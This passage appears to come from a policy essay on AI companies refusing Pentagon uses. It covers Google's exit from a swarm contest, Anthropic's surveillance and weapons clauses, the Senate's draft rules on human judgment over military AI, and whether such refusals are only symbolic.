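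Google had advanced in the contest, which asked for technology to turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for a swarm. Its ethics review apparently led it to withdraw, without a public fight or any known penalty. Two months later Google agreed to supply Gemini for "any lawful government purpose". The Next Web argues that the distinction between building a weapon and selling general access may be meaningless on a classified network, where the Pentagon could use Gemini for the same task. This slightly overstates the case, because a working swarm also needs engineers to adapt and test the model, and Google declined to provide them for this one. But xAI and OpenAI stayed in the contest, so Google's exit probably made little difference to whether the Pentagon got its software.

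Congress's response is harder to interpret. In March, weeks after the refusal, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a bill on the same two uses. The Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) describes an explicit ban on using the Pentagon's AI for domestic mass surveillance and a section on lethal autonomous weapons without human involvement. The match is too close to be a coincidence. By early June, at least four other proposals on military AI had followed, all mainly from Democrats.

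The Senate Armed Services Committee then put a version into its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define it more fully. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The Pentagon would have to track failures and near misses and record how a system selected its targets. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

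The refusal was only one reason for these provisions. Members of both parties had sought the nuclear ban since 2023, the Iran war had made AI targeting a public issue, and five days before the committee finished, Trump had ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive. Anthropic had more to do with the attention to domestic surveillance, but the committee's text on that subject is less specific than the other Democratic proposals.

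The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it isn't a version of Anthropic's weapons limit either. However, its record-keeping rules could do something no vendor's clause can, because they would apply on closed networks and to open-weight models. How well the rules worked would depend partly on the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would check that the systems perform as expected. The Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

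### Whether such a limit is only symbolic

*The Cost of Conscience* (2026), published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights a week before the Pentagon's deadline, called the dispute a test of whether responsible deployment of AI is "genuinely possible—or merely aspirational". A skeptic would answer that if an analyst runs the same search on Grok, the same people are under surveillance, so Anthropic's refusal has lost it business without protecting anyone's privacy.

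One reply is that a company is responsible for what it helps to do, even if someone else would have helped instead. That holds whether or not refusing changes the outcome, but it only partly supports Anthropic's position. Google's employees argued in April that a company could be sure of avoiding such harms only by rejecting all classified work. Anthropic accepted classified work, and its model was part of the system that US forces used while striking a reported 13,000 targets in Iran by April 6. A company can consistently support strikes that a person approves and refuse to support those that nobody does, but Anthropic could not check which kind it was supporting. Its refusal has some value as a record of the uses it did not consent to, but it cannot show that the military never used Claude in those ways.

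A developer's refusal can also reveal what a government wants. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use, then spent seven months replacing its main classified model because two clauses forbade them. This is weak evidence that it wanted the weapons use, because officials who objected to any vendor's veto would have done the same. The evidence on surveillance is stronger because, by Zvi's account, the Pentagon insisted to the end on being allowed to analyze bulk data about Americans. Without the refusal, the public would probably not have learned that this was in dispute.

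A remaining argument for the limits is that even a temporary obstacle gives lawmakers time to act. Drug makers' refusals delayed some executions for years, but nearly all of the suppliers took part. Anthropic refused alone, and the resulting delay lasted months. The Senate committee finished its draft 103 days after Trump's order, while the Pentagon was still testing replacements for Claude, so Congress had time to start writing rules but not to pass them. The delay also prevented a forbidden use only if the Pentagon would otherwise have begun one in those months and had no other tool for it. Parnell denied any such plan, and the records that could confirm or refute his denial are classified.
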